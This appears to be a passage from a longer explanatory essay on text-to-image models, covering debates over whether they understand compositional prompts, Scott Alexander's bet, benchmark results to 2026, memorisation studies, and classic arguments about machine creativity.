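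Aaronson's change of mind had the largest personal consequences, since he took a year away from his usual research to work on AI safety. He too cited both GPT-3 and DALL-E 2. Image models may still have persuaded people whom language models had not. Ramesh thought that the same kind of generalisation was "a lot more visceral and impactful" in a picture than in text. Hogarth, who had invested in Anthropic, a company that worked on AI safety, told Fortune (2022) that the popularity of Stable Diffusion and similar systems might wake people up to the dangers of AI.

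## The dispute over whether the systems understood their prompts

Marcus doubted that DALL-E 2 brought AGI closer because he thought such systems were bad at compositionality, the ability to work out what a sentence means from its words and how they fit together. "An astronaut rides a horse" and "a horse rides an astronaut" use the same words, but anyone who knows English can tell that they describe different scenes. In *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?*, Marcus (2022) called compositionality his touchstone for AI and traced this criticism of neural networks back 35 years.

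Sceptics observed that the pictures looked good but often got the relations in a prompt wrong, and they predicted that bigger systems of the same kind would keep making these mistakes.

### Red cubes and blue cubes

OpenAI's own researchers, Ramesh and colleagues, had reported that DALL-E 2 often put the colours in the wrong places when asked for "a red cube on top of a blue cube". They suspected the CLIP embedding was the cause, because it does not explicitly record which property belongs to which object.

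A much simpler embedding shows how this could happen. Suppose it added up a short list of numbers for each word, with red as (1, 0, 0), blue as (0, 1, 0) and cube as (0, 0, 1). "A red cube on a blue cube" and "a blue cube on a red cube" would both become (1, 1, 2), so no system working only from those numbers could tell them apart. CLIP does receive the order of the words, but if its embedding keeps little of that information, the result is similar.

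The team also turned pictures into embeddings and had DALL-E 2 rebuild them. The model swapped the colours of objects and in one case got their relative sizes wrong, which suggests that its errors did not come only from misreading prompts. The designers had fed the caption to the image network by a second route, partly in the hope that this would help it match attributes to objects, but it helped little.

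DALL-E 2 was also weak at writing words. The prompt "A sign that says deep learning" produced signs with garbled text. Ramesh and colleagues thought the embedding might not store spelling precisely, and DALL-E 2 also received its prompts as tokens instead of letters. If "deep" arrives as token number 4,127, for example, the number doesn't show which letters are in the word, so the system has to learn how to write each token from training pictures that contain it.

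GLIDE was better at binding, which was an early reason to doubt that diffusion models would always make these errors. Some of the errors came from a design choice OpenAI had made only months before.

### Two tests of DALL-E 2

Within weeks of the launch, *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2* (Marcus, Davis and Aaronson, 2022) reported the results of 14 prompts, with ten pictures for each. Five prompts produced at least one picture that fully matched the request, but no prompt produced ten that did.

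Some of the failures were close. One prompt described a donkey and an octopus holding opposite ends of a rope while a cat jumped over it. Every picture had a donkey, a cat, a rope and a creature with many legs, but none got more than one of the relations right. When the team asked for an old man talking to his parents, no picture showed him with two people older than he was. DALL-E 2 did better with a couple in evening dress caught in the rain without umbrellas, getting six of the first ten pictures right.

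Ten failures in a row make frequent success on a prompt unlikely. If DALL-E 2 got a prompt right a quarter of the time, the chance of ten straight failures would be only 0.75<sup>10</sup>, or about 6%. But Marcus and colleagues chose prompts that they expected to be difficult, so the score of five out of 14 is weak evidence about ordinary requests. They also pointed out that the right standard depends on the use. An artist choosing from ten pictures needs only one to be good, while a system that people rely on for safety has to be right much more often.

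Conwell and Ullman (2022) used simpler prompts in *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation* and asked other people to judge the results. Eight of their 15 relations were physical, such as *in*, *on* and *under*, and seven involved an agent, such as *pushing* and *helping*. For each relation they made five prompts by picking objects and characters mostly at random from a list of 12, which produced prompts like "a box on a knife". They kept the first 18 pictures for each prompt, 1,350 in all. Then 169 people each looked at the pictures for ten prompts and selected every picture that matched its prompt.

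On average, people accepted 22% of the pictures. The figure was 28% for relations with an agent and 17% for physical ones, and no relation scored significantly above 50%. Results also varied widely within a relation. People accepted 87% of the pictures for "a child touching a bowl" but only 11% for "a monkey touching an iguana". DALL-E 2 could easily draw a spoon in a cup but not a cup on a spoon. Conwell and Ullman concluded that it had probably seen many spoons in cups and had not learned what *in* and *on* mean.

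The 22% probably understates how well DALL-E 2 handled relations, because raters could also reject a picture if the iguana didn't look like an iguana. The raters saw only DALL-E 2's pictures, so there is no figure for how many human drawings of a box on a knife they would have accepted. Even so, a person can easily draw a teacup under a cylinder, and DALL-E 2 did worst on physical relations like this.

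### Alexander's bet

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, ran into the same errors while trying to design stained-glass windows with DALL-E 2. He guessed that a slightly better language model would solve most of them, perhaps after "a few months of future research". A reader named Vitor replied that a true solution seemed "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building human-level AI, and in June 2022 the two bet $100 on the question.

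In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, Alexander reasoned that such predictions had a poor record. He took nine prompts that Marcus had used to show the weaknesses of the language model GPT-2 and gave them to a newer version of GPT-3. It got five to seven right, depending on how strictly one marked it. He also tried similar prompts of his own, in case OpenAI had fixed only the published ones. Extrapolating from this, he expected a DALL-E 3 that was bigger "but otherwise basically no different" to solve all of DALL-E 2's problems within a year or two.

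The sample of text problems was small, and Alexander marked the answers himself. He allowed that Marcus could be right that machines lack real intelligence, and argued only that these errors were poor evidence for it. Marcus then offered to bet that he and Davis could find many failures in GPT-4 within a day of getting access. Alexander declined the bet in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* because he also expected them to succeed, and his disagreement with Marcus was mainly about what those failures would mean.

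Under Alexander's bet with Vitor, the best image model available on 1 June 2025 would make ten pictures for each of five prompts. Alexander would win if at least three prompts each produced at least one picture that was correct in every detail. Gwern would settle disagreements. The table shows how successive systems did.

| Prompt, shortened | Imagen, September 2022 | DALL-E 3, January 2024 | Imagen 3, December 2024 | ChatGPT 4o, June 2025 |
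|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stained glass: woman in a library, raven on her shoulder, key in the raven's mouth | No | No (0 of 10) | No | Yes |
| Oil painting: man in a factory looks at a cat in a top hat | Yes | Yes (9 of 10) | Yes | Yes |
| Digital art: child rides a llama that has a bell on its tail | Raters split | No (0 of 10) | Yes | Yes |
| 3D render: astronaut holds a fox that is wearing lipstick | No | No (0 of 10) | No | Yes |
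| Pixel art: farmer in a cathedral holds a red basketball | No | Yes (2 of 10) | Yes | Yes |

#### An early declaration of victory

In September 2022, Alexander claimed to have won the bet, in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. A reader who worked at Google had run the prompts through the company's unreleased systems, with robots in place of people because Imagen would not draw humans. By Alexander's count, Imagen passed three prompts, Parti two, and DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion none.

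Surge AI, a company that pays people to evaluate AI systems, had ten raters check Imagen's pictures against the prompts. The cat was the only picture they clearly accepted. They split five to five on the llama, whose bell looked more like a globe, and nobody thought the robot with the basketball looked like a farmer. Surge AI also asked people who had not seen the prompts to guess them from the pictures, which was a useful check because people who know what a picture should contain may see it where others don't. Nobody mentioned lipstick on the fox or a bell on the llama's tail. Alexander withdrew his claim after these tests.

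Marcus objected that counting the best of ten pictures was too generous. He also compared three successes in five with tossing coins, but that comparison is weak, since a picture has almost no chance of showing a bell on a llama's tail by luck. His better objection was that success on five prompts is weak evidence of success on thousands of others. He would have preferred Winoground, a much larger test in which a program matches pictures to captions that use the same words in different orders. People scored about 90% on it, and the models tested by then were hardly better than chance. But Winoground uses existing pictures, so it would not have shown directly how well Imagen could draw.

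#### The settlement

By then, some forecasters expected the remaining problems to disappear quickly. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) shows a 90% community forecast that Edwin Chen, who ran Surge AI, would judge that a model had passed by the end of 2023. No model passed, and many forecasters had now expected too much. *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* (Chen, 2024) credited DALL-E 3 with two of the five prompts and Midjourney with none. By Shannon's formula, this result was a surprise of −log₂(0.1), or about 3.3 bits, to someone who had forecast 90%. Alexander later quoted a figure of 62% from prediction markets, which would mean only 1.4 bits.

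Imagen 3 may have been good enough to win Alexander the bet in late 2024. Alexander gave it three out of five, while *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a post on LessWrong, gave it four. On 1 June 2025 a reader ran the prompts through ChatGPT 4o, and it passed all five at the first attempt. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, though he counted the basketball as red only after allowing for a yellow tint over the whole picture.

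An even-money bet made sense for Vitor only if he gave Alexander less than a 50% chance of winning, so the result should have surprised him by more than one bit. Alexander was right that three years would be enough but wrong that a few months would be, and DALL-E 3 did not solve everything, though he had expected it to. The bet also did not test whether model size alone was responsible. OpenAI's later image models make a picture piece by piece, more like the first DALL-E than DALL-E 2, so a change of method may have helped.

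In Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander mentioned that 4o still got a harder prompt wrong, one that combined a fox wearing lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a specified headline, and a raven with a key in its mouth. Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, accepted that Alexander had won but denied that AI had mastered compositionality. He noted that the five prompts had been public for three years and could have entered the training data. His new prompt asked for five characters in a row, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and 4o failed it four times running. Still, he found 4o "markedly better than DALL-E 2", and it correctly drew another of his prompts, a scientist in a nightclub with a basketball balanced on a frisbee.

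### Image models in 2025 and 2026

Marcus's worry about published prompts applies less to tests that use many new prompts. In *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025), Fu, Lee and colleagues first repeated Conwell and Ullman's study with DALL-E 3, rewording 25 of the 75 prompts to satisfy OpenAI's content rules. Scores rose for every relation. For *in*, *on* and *near*, people accepted more than 80% of DALL-E 3's pictures, compared with under 40% of DALL-E 2's.

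Then the team reversed the prompts, so that a tiger chasing a rabbit became a rabbit chasing a tiger. DALL-E 3 did significantly worse, particularly with *chasing*, *in* and *on*. Reversal made almost no difference to *near* and *touching*, as one would expect, because those relations mean the same in both directions. Most prompts with two relations also got low scores.

For simpler prompts, researchers often use GenEval, a test from 2023 in which a program checks the pictures automatically. The best score was 0.61 out of 1 when it came out and had risen to about 0.90 by 2026, according to Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026), in *GenOlympiad*. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) and *Mamoda2.5* (2026) give these scores for two of the models:

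| Model | Counting | Position | Binding colours to objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

These scores are probably too low, because the checking program makes mistakes. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, argued that the judges in fixed tests fall behind as image models change. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) cites their finding that people judged 96.7% of one Google model's pictures correct, while GenEval gave the model 82.1%. *EPIC* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 reviewed 227 pictures that GenEval had failed and judged that 190 met the prompt. An AI reviewer can be wrong too, but both results suggest that the best models could almost always follow prompts as simple as the one about the red and blue cubes.

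The systems also got better at writing text in images. *SenseNova-U1* (2026) lists GPT Image 1 with a score of 0.857 out of 1 for written text, and Qwen-Image with 0.891. In April 2026 Willison shared a picture from ChatGPT Images 2.0 of a horse riding an astronaut, who was riding a pelican, which was riding a bicycle. A road sign in the background read "WHY ARE YOU LIKE THIS", and he confirmed that it was not in the prompt.

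#### Several conditions at once

Performance falls when a prompt sets several conditions. In *LogicVal*, Abraham, Alirezaie and Rahnama (2026) asked for scenes of three to nine cubes, spheres and cylinders that had to satisfy one, three or six constraints. A constraint could be as simple as "there are at least three red objects", or could require every cube to have a sphere behind it. Two of the researchers labelled the objects in every picture, so the results did not depend on a faulty checking program.

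| Constraints in the prompt | Gemini 3 Pro Image | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 58% |
| 3 | 48% | 20% |
| 6 | 20% | 0% |

If Gemini's mistakes on different constraints had been independent, it would have satisfied three at once about 0.85³ = 61% of the time, and six about 0.85⁶ = 38%. The actual drop was steeper, but each group had only 25 sets of constraints, so the difference could partly be chance. Many of GPT-Image-2's errors were in counting. When Abraham and colleagues ignored the total number of objects, its score on single constraints rose from 58% to 83%. They used cheap settings and made one picture per prompt, so both models could probably do better.

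Hu and colleagues collected 801 of the hardest prompts they could find. One is for 23 dice that add up to 131, and another is for a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun. The table gives the percentage of pictures that met every requirement.

| System | Written text | Quantity and precision | Space and 3D | All nine categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1 | 11.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 5.2 |
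| GPT-Image-2.5 | 30.4 | 13.2 | 18.4 | 14.9 |
| Nano Banana Pro (another name for Gemini 3 Pro Image) | 41.5 | 17.1 | 11.2 | 23.9 |
| GPT-Image-2.5, prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.2 | 24.3 | 12.5 | 33.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing by writing code | 65.4 | 40.8 | 26.7 | 40.5 |

The low scores partly reflect the choice of prompts, but the last two rows suggest where some of the difficulty lies. A language model that rewrites the prompt can work out the number on each die before the image model starts. This more than doubled GPT-Image-2.5's overall score but did not help with space and 3D. GPT-6 Astra, a language model that wrote a program to draw each picture, followed the prompts best, although its pictures were less attractive.

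### What would count as understanding

The prediction that these errors would last was wrong about simple prompts but has held up better for long and unusual ones. By 2025, image models could usually put a named object on, in or near another, and by 2026 the best ones could write a legible sign and get most short prompts right. In 2025 Marcus predicted that counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. With a year to go, the results from Hu and colleagues support his prediction, though each new set of counterexamples has had to be harder than the last.

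Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, still considered it unclear whether image models succeed because they grasp causes or only because they match patterns. Their title refers to Bertrand Russell's example of a bird that gets food every morning and concludes that it always will. The bird is right until the day the farmer kills it, so its long run of correct predictions does not show that it knew why the food came.

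Conwell and Ullman argued that a system that had learned the rule for *on* should apply it to any two objects, so its success should not depend on how familiar the scene is. DALL-E 3's trouble with reversed prompts partly supports them. But when Fu and colleagues had GPT-3 estimate how likely each prompt was as a sentence, the correlation with people's ratings was only 0.09, so familiarity measured this way explained very little. The models tested by Abraham and colleagues also drew arbitrary arrangements of cubes and spheres, and Gemini satisfied more than 90% of the constraints on single objects, which is hard to explain by recall of familiar scenes alone.

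The same test includes better evidence for the sceptics. Abraham and colleagues wrote 129 self-contradictory prompts and told the models to return an empty scene whenever a description was impossible. Gemini did so for 23% of them, and GPT-Image-2 almost never did. Someone who understood both the description and the instruction would usually notice the contradiction, at least with time to check. *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* (2025), a survey of research on negation, counting and spatial relations, goes further and attributes failures in these areas to a basic mismatch between this sort of logic and models built to make plausible pictures.

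Alexander thinks there is no sharp line between matching patterns and understanding. In his view, a system moves from matching shallow patterns to matching deeper ones, and people call it understanding once the patterns are as deep as those humans can match. He compared 4o's failure on his long prompt to a person trying to remember a complicated request after hearing it once, and expected models to improve when they could draw one part, check the prompt and continue. If he is right, the scores for three and six constraints should approach the score for one as models learn to plan and check. Sceptics who accept that test could be proved wrong by it, but those who define understanding as something no picture could reveal can't use the misplaced cubes of 2022 as evidence that the models lacked it.

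## Earlier arguments that machines cannot be creative, and how they fared

People argued about whether machines could be creative long before DALL-E 2. Some of their arguments include a claim about what machines can produce, which a generated picture can refute. Others depend on what "creative" and "art" mean, so they would apply even to a machine that painted like Rembrandt. The best-known arguments combine both kinds of premise, so each premise has to be checked separately.

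### Lovelace's objection

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. Lovelace, in *Sketch of the Analytical Engine invented by Charles Babbage, Esq*, wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". As an argument against creative machines, this becomes:

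1. A machine does only what people know how to order it to do.
2. Carrying out an order doesn't originate anything.
3. So machines originate nothing.

The first premise holds for AARON, since Cohen wrote its rules himself. Whether it holds for DALL-E 2 depends on what "know how" means. Anyone could get a picture of a corgi on a beach by typing the words, but nobody, including the people who built the system, could have written out instructions for painting one. The builders wrote a training procedure, which set billions of numbers. If the premise means only that a computer follows its program, it is still true, and no picture could refute it. If it means that people must know how to do the task themselves, DALL-E 2 is a counterexample, though not the first. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, mentions a draughts program from the 1950s that learned to beat its programmer.

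The second premise was doubtful even in 1843. A painter commissioned to paint a portrait is carrying out an order, but the order leaves most decisions about the picture to the painter, who gets credit for them.

Good pictures from a computer would not have refuted Lovelace herself, because she did not rule out machine art. She thought the engine "might compose elaborate and scientific pieces of music" if someone could express the rules of harmony in a suitable form.

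Turing replied to Lovelace's objection in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He restated it as the claim that a machine can never "take us by surprise", and answered that machines surprised him all the time, often because he had been hasty in working out what they would do. He expected critics to say that the surprise came from a creative act in his own mind, but wrote that this would be equally true if a person or a book had surprised him.

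The image generators easily met this standard, since they surprised even Aditya Ramesh, who had helped build two of them. But *What got lost in translation*, an essay on the University of Birmingham's website, calls it peculiar that Turing replaced originating with surprising. The complaint is fair, because DALL-E 2's pictures startled people who had seen only the first DALL-E more than people who had read about GLIDE, and the same picture can't be original for only one of these groups. Hertzmann (2018), in *Can Computers Create Art?*, gives the example of the Mandelbrot set, a beautiful and endlessly detailed mathematical figure. Its formula fits in one sentence and produces very surprising pictures, but nobody calls the formula creative.

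Turing's other answer has held up better. He suggested building a simple program and teaching it like a child, and asked how anyone could be certain that their own original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". Text-to-image models learn from examples, but if learning from other people's pictures rules out originality, few human painters are original either.

### Boden and the avocado armchair

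Frey and Osborne had borrowed Boden's definition of creativity as the ability to produce things that are new and valuable. Her later definition, in the National Humanities Center's *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), added that they must also be surprising. The avocado armchair that DALL-E drew in January 2021 is a good test case.

Boden separates ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. A child who works out something already in textbooks is creative only in the first sense. The nearest equivalent for DALL-E is that an avocado armchair would be new to it if none appeared among its 250 million training pictures. Outsiders can't check this, because OpenAI did not release the pictures. It is also hard to show that the chair was new in history, since a furniture designer may already have had the idea. The chair did surprise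 people, and Ramesh thought such blends looked usable, so it has a reasonable claim to Boden's other two properties, surprise and value.

She also describes three ways of being creative: combining familiar ideas, exploring an existing style, and transforming a style so that previously impossible ideas become possible.

The armchair is a combination. In 2009 Boden thought this was the hardest of the three for a computer, although it is the easiest for people. Any program can put two ideas together, but most pairs are pointless, and picking out the good ones takes vast knowledge of the world. Her example was Macbeth's description of sleep as something that "knits up the ravelled sleeve of care". To understand this, a reader has to know that people knit to mend clothes as well as to make them, and that sleep eases a worried mind. One of the best programs of the time produced riddles such as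 "What do you call a depressed train? A low-comotive." Boden thought a computer could in principle match people at this, but that it would be extremely difficult.

Twelve years later, DALL-E was best known for its combinations. Its training pictures supplied much of the knowledge that Boden had found missing, and its method resembled the one she described, since it made 512 pictures and CLIP picked out the best. But CLIP selected for a good match to the caption, not for wit, and a person had already chosen the two ideas. DALL-E would have attempted any other pair just as readily. Its own contribution was to work out how they fit together. An avocado has a skin, a hollow and a stone, an armchair has a back, a seat and arms, and the prompt doesn't specify which goes with which. Deciding that is a real part of a designer's job, though arguably a smaller part than coming up with the idea for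 the chair.

The new systems did best at exploration. Boden thought computers were already fairly good at it, with AARON as a prime example, as long as someone could state the rules of a style clearly enough to program them. Art historians spend whole careers trying to do that. Diffusion models learned styles from examples, so nobody had to state the rules. This matters a great deal for illustration, since Boden believed that even the most original professionals spend nearly all their time exploring. An illustrator who paints another fox in a familiar style is exploring in this sense.

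The avocado armchair leaves the rules of furniture as they were, so it isn't a transformation in Boden's sense. Her example is the chemist Friedrich von Kekulé, who proposed that benzene was a ring when chemists had assumed that such molecules were strings, and so opened up a new branch of chemistry. A computer can easily break rules, and by 1991 the artist Karl Sims had a program that altered its own rules at random and made pictures quite unlike their predecessors. But it couldn't keep to any style it found, and a person had to pick out the good results. People also have to accept a transformation, which can take decades. Boden notes that Van Gogh sold one painting in his lifetime. The pictures of 2022 therefore give no reason to think that machines could transform a field in this way, though it was too early to rule it out.

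### Do the systems only copy?

If image generators only reproduce their training pictures, nothing they make is new in either of Boden's senses. The size of Stable Diffusion's image network counts against the strongest version of this objection. The network has 890 million adjustable numbers and trained on at least 160 million pictures, which leaves fewer than six numbers per picture, while even a compressed picture takes 16,384. It therefore can't have kept detailed copies of most of its training pictures, though it could have kept copies of some.

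Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022) looked for copies of training pictures in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*. They counted a picture as copied if it contained the same object as a training picture, apart from small changes such as flipping or cropping. Diffusion models trained on 300 or 3,000 photographs of faces often reproduced whole photographs. With the full collection of faces, the closest matches were very similar but not identical. Stable Diffusion was trained on far more pictures but still copied some, sometimes by combining a memorized object with a memorized background. The team probably missed many copies because it searched only 12 million of the roughly two billion training pictures.

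Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, set out to recover as many training pictures as they could:

1. They found the 350,000 pictures with the most near-duplicates in Stable Diffusion's training data.
2. They used each picture's caption as a prompt and generated 500 pictures from it, 175 million in all.
3. They looked for prompts where at least ten of the 500 pictures were nearly identical. Different random noise should give different pictures, so repetition suggests memory.
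4. They compared the suspicious pictures with the originals.

To compare two pictures *a* and *b* with *d* colour values each, they calculated

distance = √(Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)² / d)

and counted a distance of 0.15 or less as a copy. On this scale, two identical pictures score 0, and brightening every value of one by 0.1 would give a distance of 0.1. They also tried the method on Imagen, and on the training pictures that were least like any others:

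| System | Training pictures they tried to recover | Copies found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 350,000 most duplicated | 94 | 0.03% |
| Imagen | 1,000 most duplicated | 23 | 2.3% |
| Stable Diffusion | 10,000 most unusual | 0 | 0% |
| Imagen | 500 most unusual | 3 | 0.6% |

When the team also judged by eye, the first figure rose to 109, or about one in 3,200. The first two rows exaggerate the difference between the systems, because the top 1,000 pictures in a collection have more duplicates than the top 350,000. But the results for unusual pictures also suggest that Imagen memorised more. If Stable Diffusion had memorised those pictures as often as Imagen did, the team should have found about 60 in 10,000 attempts. Nasr and colleagues thought Imagen memorised more because it was larger and had trained for longer on fewer pictures.

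These rates don't show how often an ordinary user gets a copy, because the team chose the pictures most likely to have been memorised. Most of the copies it found were of pictures with at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data. But the team also defined a copy narrowly. It did not count a recognisable photograph of Barack Obama that Stable Diffusion could produce, because it was not close to any single training picture.

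*A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (2023) cites an estimate that almost a third of the first Stable Diffusion's two billion training pictures were near-duplicates. It also reports recovering training pictures from Midjourney. According to *MemBench* (2024), removing duplicates from the training data reduced memorisation in Stable Diffusion 2 but did not eliminate it. The same study got Stable Diffusion to reproduce pictures of shirts that were on sale at the time.

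The claim that the systems only copy is therefore false, but they do sometimes copy, and a user usually cannot tell when. A particular picture, such as the avocado armchair, is probably new, but this is not certain.

### Riedl's test

Mark Riedl, who tried DALL-E in 2021 with a shrimp in pyjamas flying a kite, had published a test of machine creativity seven years earlier. It replaced the Lovelace Test of 2001, which a machine passed only if its designer could not explain how it had produced its work. Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, objected that no machine could beat the old test, because anyone able to build the machine could also explain its output, given enough time. In Riedl's version:

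1. An evaluator chooses a type of work, such as a painting or a story, and a set of constraints in ordinary language.
2. A referee rejects any request that would be unrealistic for an average person.
3. The machine produces the work.
4. The evaluator decides whether it is the right type of work and meets every constraint.

Beauty doesn't count, and the work need not be better than an unskilled person could manage. The evaluator starts with one constraint and adds another each time until the machine fails. The score is the average number of challenges passed. If three evaluators see a machine pass two, three and seven challenges, it scores 4. (Riedl's formula would give 5, because it averages the numbers of the challenges that the machine failed.)

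Riedl set no pass mark, so 2022 systems could not pass the test as a whole, but they did pass individual challenges. Imagen's oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat would have satisfied most evaluators. But Conwell and Ullman's raters rejected most of DALL-E 2's pictures, even though almost anyone could have sketched what the prompts asked for. Riedl also didn't specify how many attempts a machine gets, and the best of ten pictures would do much better than the first.

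Later models would still struggle. Gemini 3 Pro Image, for example, would pass an average of about 1.8 challenges before failing, judging by its results in the 2026 test with cubes and spheres and assuming its success rate fell evenly between one, three and six constraints. It would probably do better with ordinary requests, because the test's constraints were unusually mathematical.

Riedl claimed that a high score would show human-level intelligence only for certain kinds of work. His main example was stories, which require planning and a grasp of what other people think, so a high score for pictures would not have shown human-level intelligence.

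### Blind comparisons

Boden suggested in 2010 that an art program would pass a kind of Turing test if people could not tell its work from a human's, or if they thought it had as much aesthetic value. Gajewska (2025), in *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence*, tested DALL-E 2 by both standards on 46 Polish master's students of cognitive or computer science. The students rated how much they liked four pictures, from 1 to 5. They then tried to pick the machine's picture from each of five pairs, which had one human and one DALL-E 2 picture, and finally judged three pictures one at a time. In some conditions they did no better than chance, and they liked the machine-made pictures about as much as the human ones.

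The study is too small to support much, because it compared ratings of only two machine-made pictures and two human ones. A different choice of paintings could have changed the result. Gajewska took the DALL-E 2 pictures from OpenAI's own social media posts, which probably showed the system at its best. But one of them was the well-known astronaut on a horse, and some students may have recognised it, which could have biased the ratings the other way.

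Larger studies have mostly asked people to tell generated pictures from photographs. Gajewska cites a 2023 study in which participants classified 61% of pictures of people correctly, when the researchers had expected 85%. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), participants correctly identified 76% of generated pictures and 74% of photographs, where guessing would give 50%. Before the researchers excluded some participants for low accuracy, the share who correctly identified a given generated picture ranged from 32% to 99%, and a few pictures fooled most people. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) cites one study in which accuracy fell substantially with more advanced models, and another, in several countries, in which people often did no better than chance.

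Turing had predicted that by 2000 people would identify the machine no more than 70% of the time after five minutes of conversation. Applied to pictures, that threshold makes 61% a pass and 76% a narrow failure. But a generated photograph of a dull office can fool everybody without being creative, so these studies are relevant to Boden's first standard but provide little evidence about creativity.

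People may also judge a picture by who they think made it. Gajewska describes a 2020 experiment in which viewers found paintings more beautiful, novel and meaningful when the researchers presented them as human work. The composer David Cope had already faced the same problem with Emmy, his program for writing music in the style of Bach, Chopin and others. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had thought a program of this kind couldn't write such music, until he played some of Emmy's mazurkas. But Boden recounts that some listeners refused even to hear Emmy's music, and others valued it less because a computer could produce endless amounts of it. In 2005 Cope destroyed the database Emmy relied on, partly so that its output would be finite, like a human composer's.

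### Arguments that no picture can refute

Hertzmann offers a reason why the maker should matter, even if Emmy's critics were prejudiced. He argues that art is an interaction between social agents, meaning beings that deserve empathy and ethical consideration, and that a computer can't make art because it isn't a social agent. He compares art to exchanging presents and getting married, which nobody does with a coffee machine or a car. To support this, he argues that quality doesn't determine whether something is art, since a child's clumsy drawing is art while the Grand Canyon and a honeycomb, though beautiful, are not.

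Better pictures don't affect either premise. Someone could reject the first because a person can enjoy a painting without knowing or caring who made it. Hertzmann would probably reply that people can enjoy a canyon in the same way, and a canyon isn't art. New developments could more easily overturn the second premise. Hertzmann named some that could, including AI with human-level intelligence and consciousness, and a conversational program that people came to treat as a companion and could ask for a picture. By 2025 ChatGPT partly fit that last description, since it could hold a conversation and draw on request, but Hertzmann had warned that people can mistake a shallow program for a social being.

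Hertzmann also wrote in his essay that computer art took "considerable time and effort from human artists", and he expected this to hold for all foreseeable systems. This proved wrong four years later, in 2022, when users could generate an image from a single sentence. He was right, however, that beginners would get simpler tools.

A related argument is that art requires an intention, which a program lacks. Hertzmann thought a program could easily imitate having one. It might combine a random news story with a random attitude, hire people online to turn the idea into a picture, and write an artist's statement. He still expected viewers to treat the programmer as the real artist, which suggests that they want a person behind the intention and not just a stated aim.

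The obvious reply is that a text-to-image model doesn't need an intention, because the person who writes the prompt has one. This is compatible with Hertzmann's theory, in which the computer is a tool and any human can be an artist. Photography is a precedent. After 1839 many people denied that it could be art because a machine made the picture, but photographers chose the subject, the moment and the print. The first photography exhibition at an American art museum opened in 1910.

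Prompts vary enormously in how much intention they contain. Oppenlaender (2022), in *The Creativity of Text-to-Image Generation*, got attractive pictures by typing song lyrics, single letters and emojis. He hand-picked his examples, but they show that a good picture can come from almost no thought. Suppose Anna spends an evening rewording a prompt until the raven looks the way she imagined it, while Ben types an emoji and keeps the first result. Their pictures might be equally good, so nobody could tell from the pictures alone who had intended what. Oppenlaender therefore locates the human creativity in the process of refining prompts, choosing among the results and learning from other people online.

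Even Anna's intention doesn't settle who deserves the credit. A customer who asks a painter for a dog on a beach also supplies the idea, and people still call the painter the artist. If the program can't be the artist, the credit for everything Anna left open has to go to her, to the programmers, or to the people who made the pictures the program learned from.

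## How artists and illustrators reacted

Many artists whose work was used to train the programs were angry in 2022. Some objected that companies had not asked permission, some expected to lose income, and some felt that typing a prompt took the meaning out of a craft they had spent years learning.

Artists can object to image generators over consent, income or the loss of satisfying work, and any of these complaints can arise without the others. If a company trains a model only on paintings that are out of copyright, an illustrator who paints foxes for publishers has no complaint about consent, but the publishers can still stop hiring her. If they pay her the usual fee to touch up generated foxes, her income is safe, but she may no longer think the job worth doing. If the model was trained on her pictures without her permission but its foxes are too poor to publish, she keeps her work and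 can still object to the use of her pictures.

### What illustrators had expected

At least one well-known illustrator, James Gurney, who wrote and illustrated the *Dinotopia* books, had noticed the technology early. According to a 2017 post on his blog, computers were starting to get good at painting a bird from a description. The remark was about skill, though, and the ability to paint a small bird was far from a threat to commercial illustration.

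By 2021 there was a stronger reason to raise the question of consent. Adding "trending on artstation" to a prompt improved the picture, which indicated that the programs had learned from professional illustrators' work. An early generator, Disco Diffusion, offered the name of a living illustrator, Greg Rutkowski, as an example prompt, according to MIT Technology Review's *This artist is dominating AI-generated art. And he's not happy about it* (2022). Users soon had many such phrases. *A Taxonomy of Prompt Modifiers for Text-To-Image Generation* (Oppenlaender, 2022) sorts them into six types, based on a three-month study of the online communities where people shared them.

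The threat to income was harder to see. The free tools of 2021 made pictures too blurred to sell, and Frey and Osborne had rated illustration as one of the safer jobs. Alexandra Francis, who illustrated the cover of the Oxford report, had found a generated picture useful as a starting point. An illustrator who knew all this in March 2022 could reasonably have thought of the programs as a source of ideas. It would be understandable if few illustrators discussed losing work to them, though some may have.

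### The Colorado State Fair

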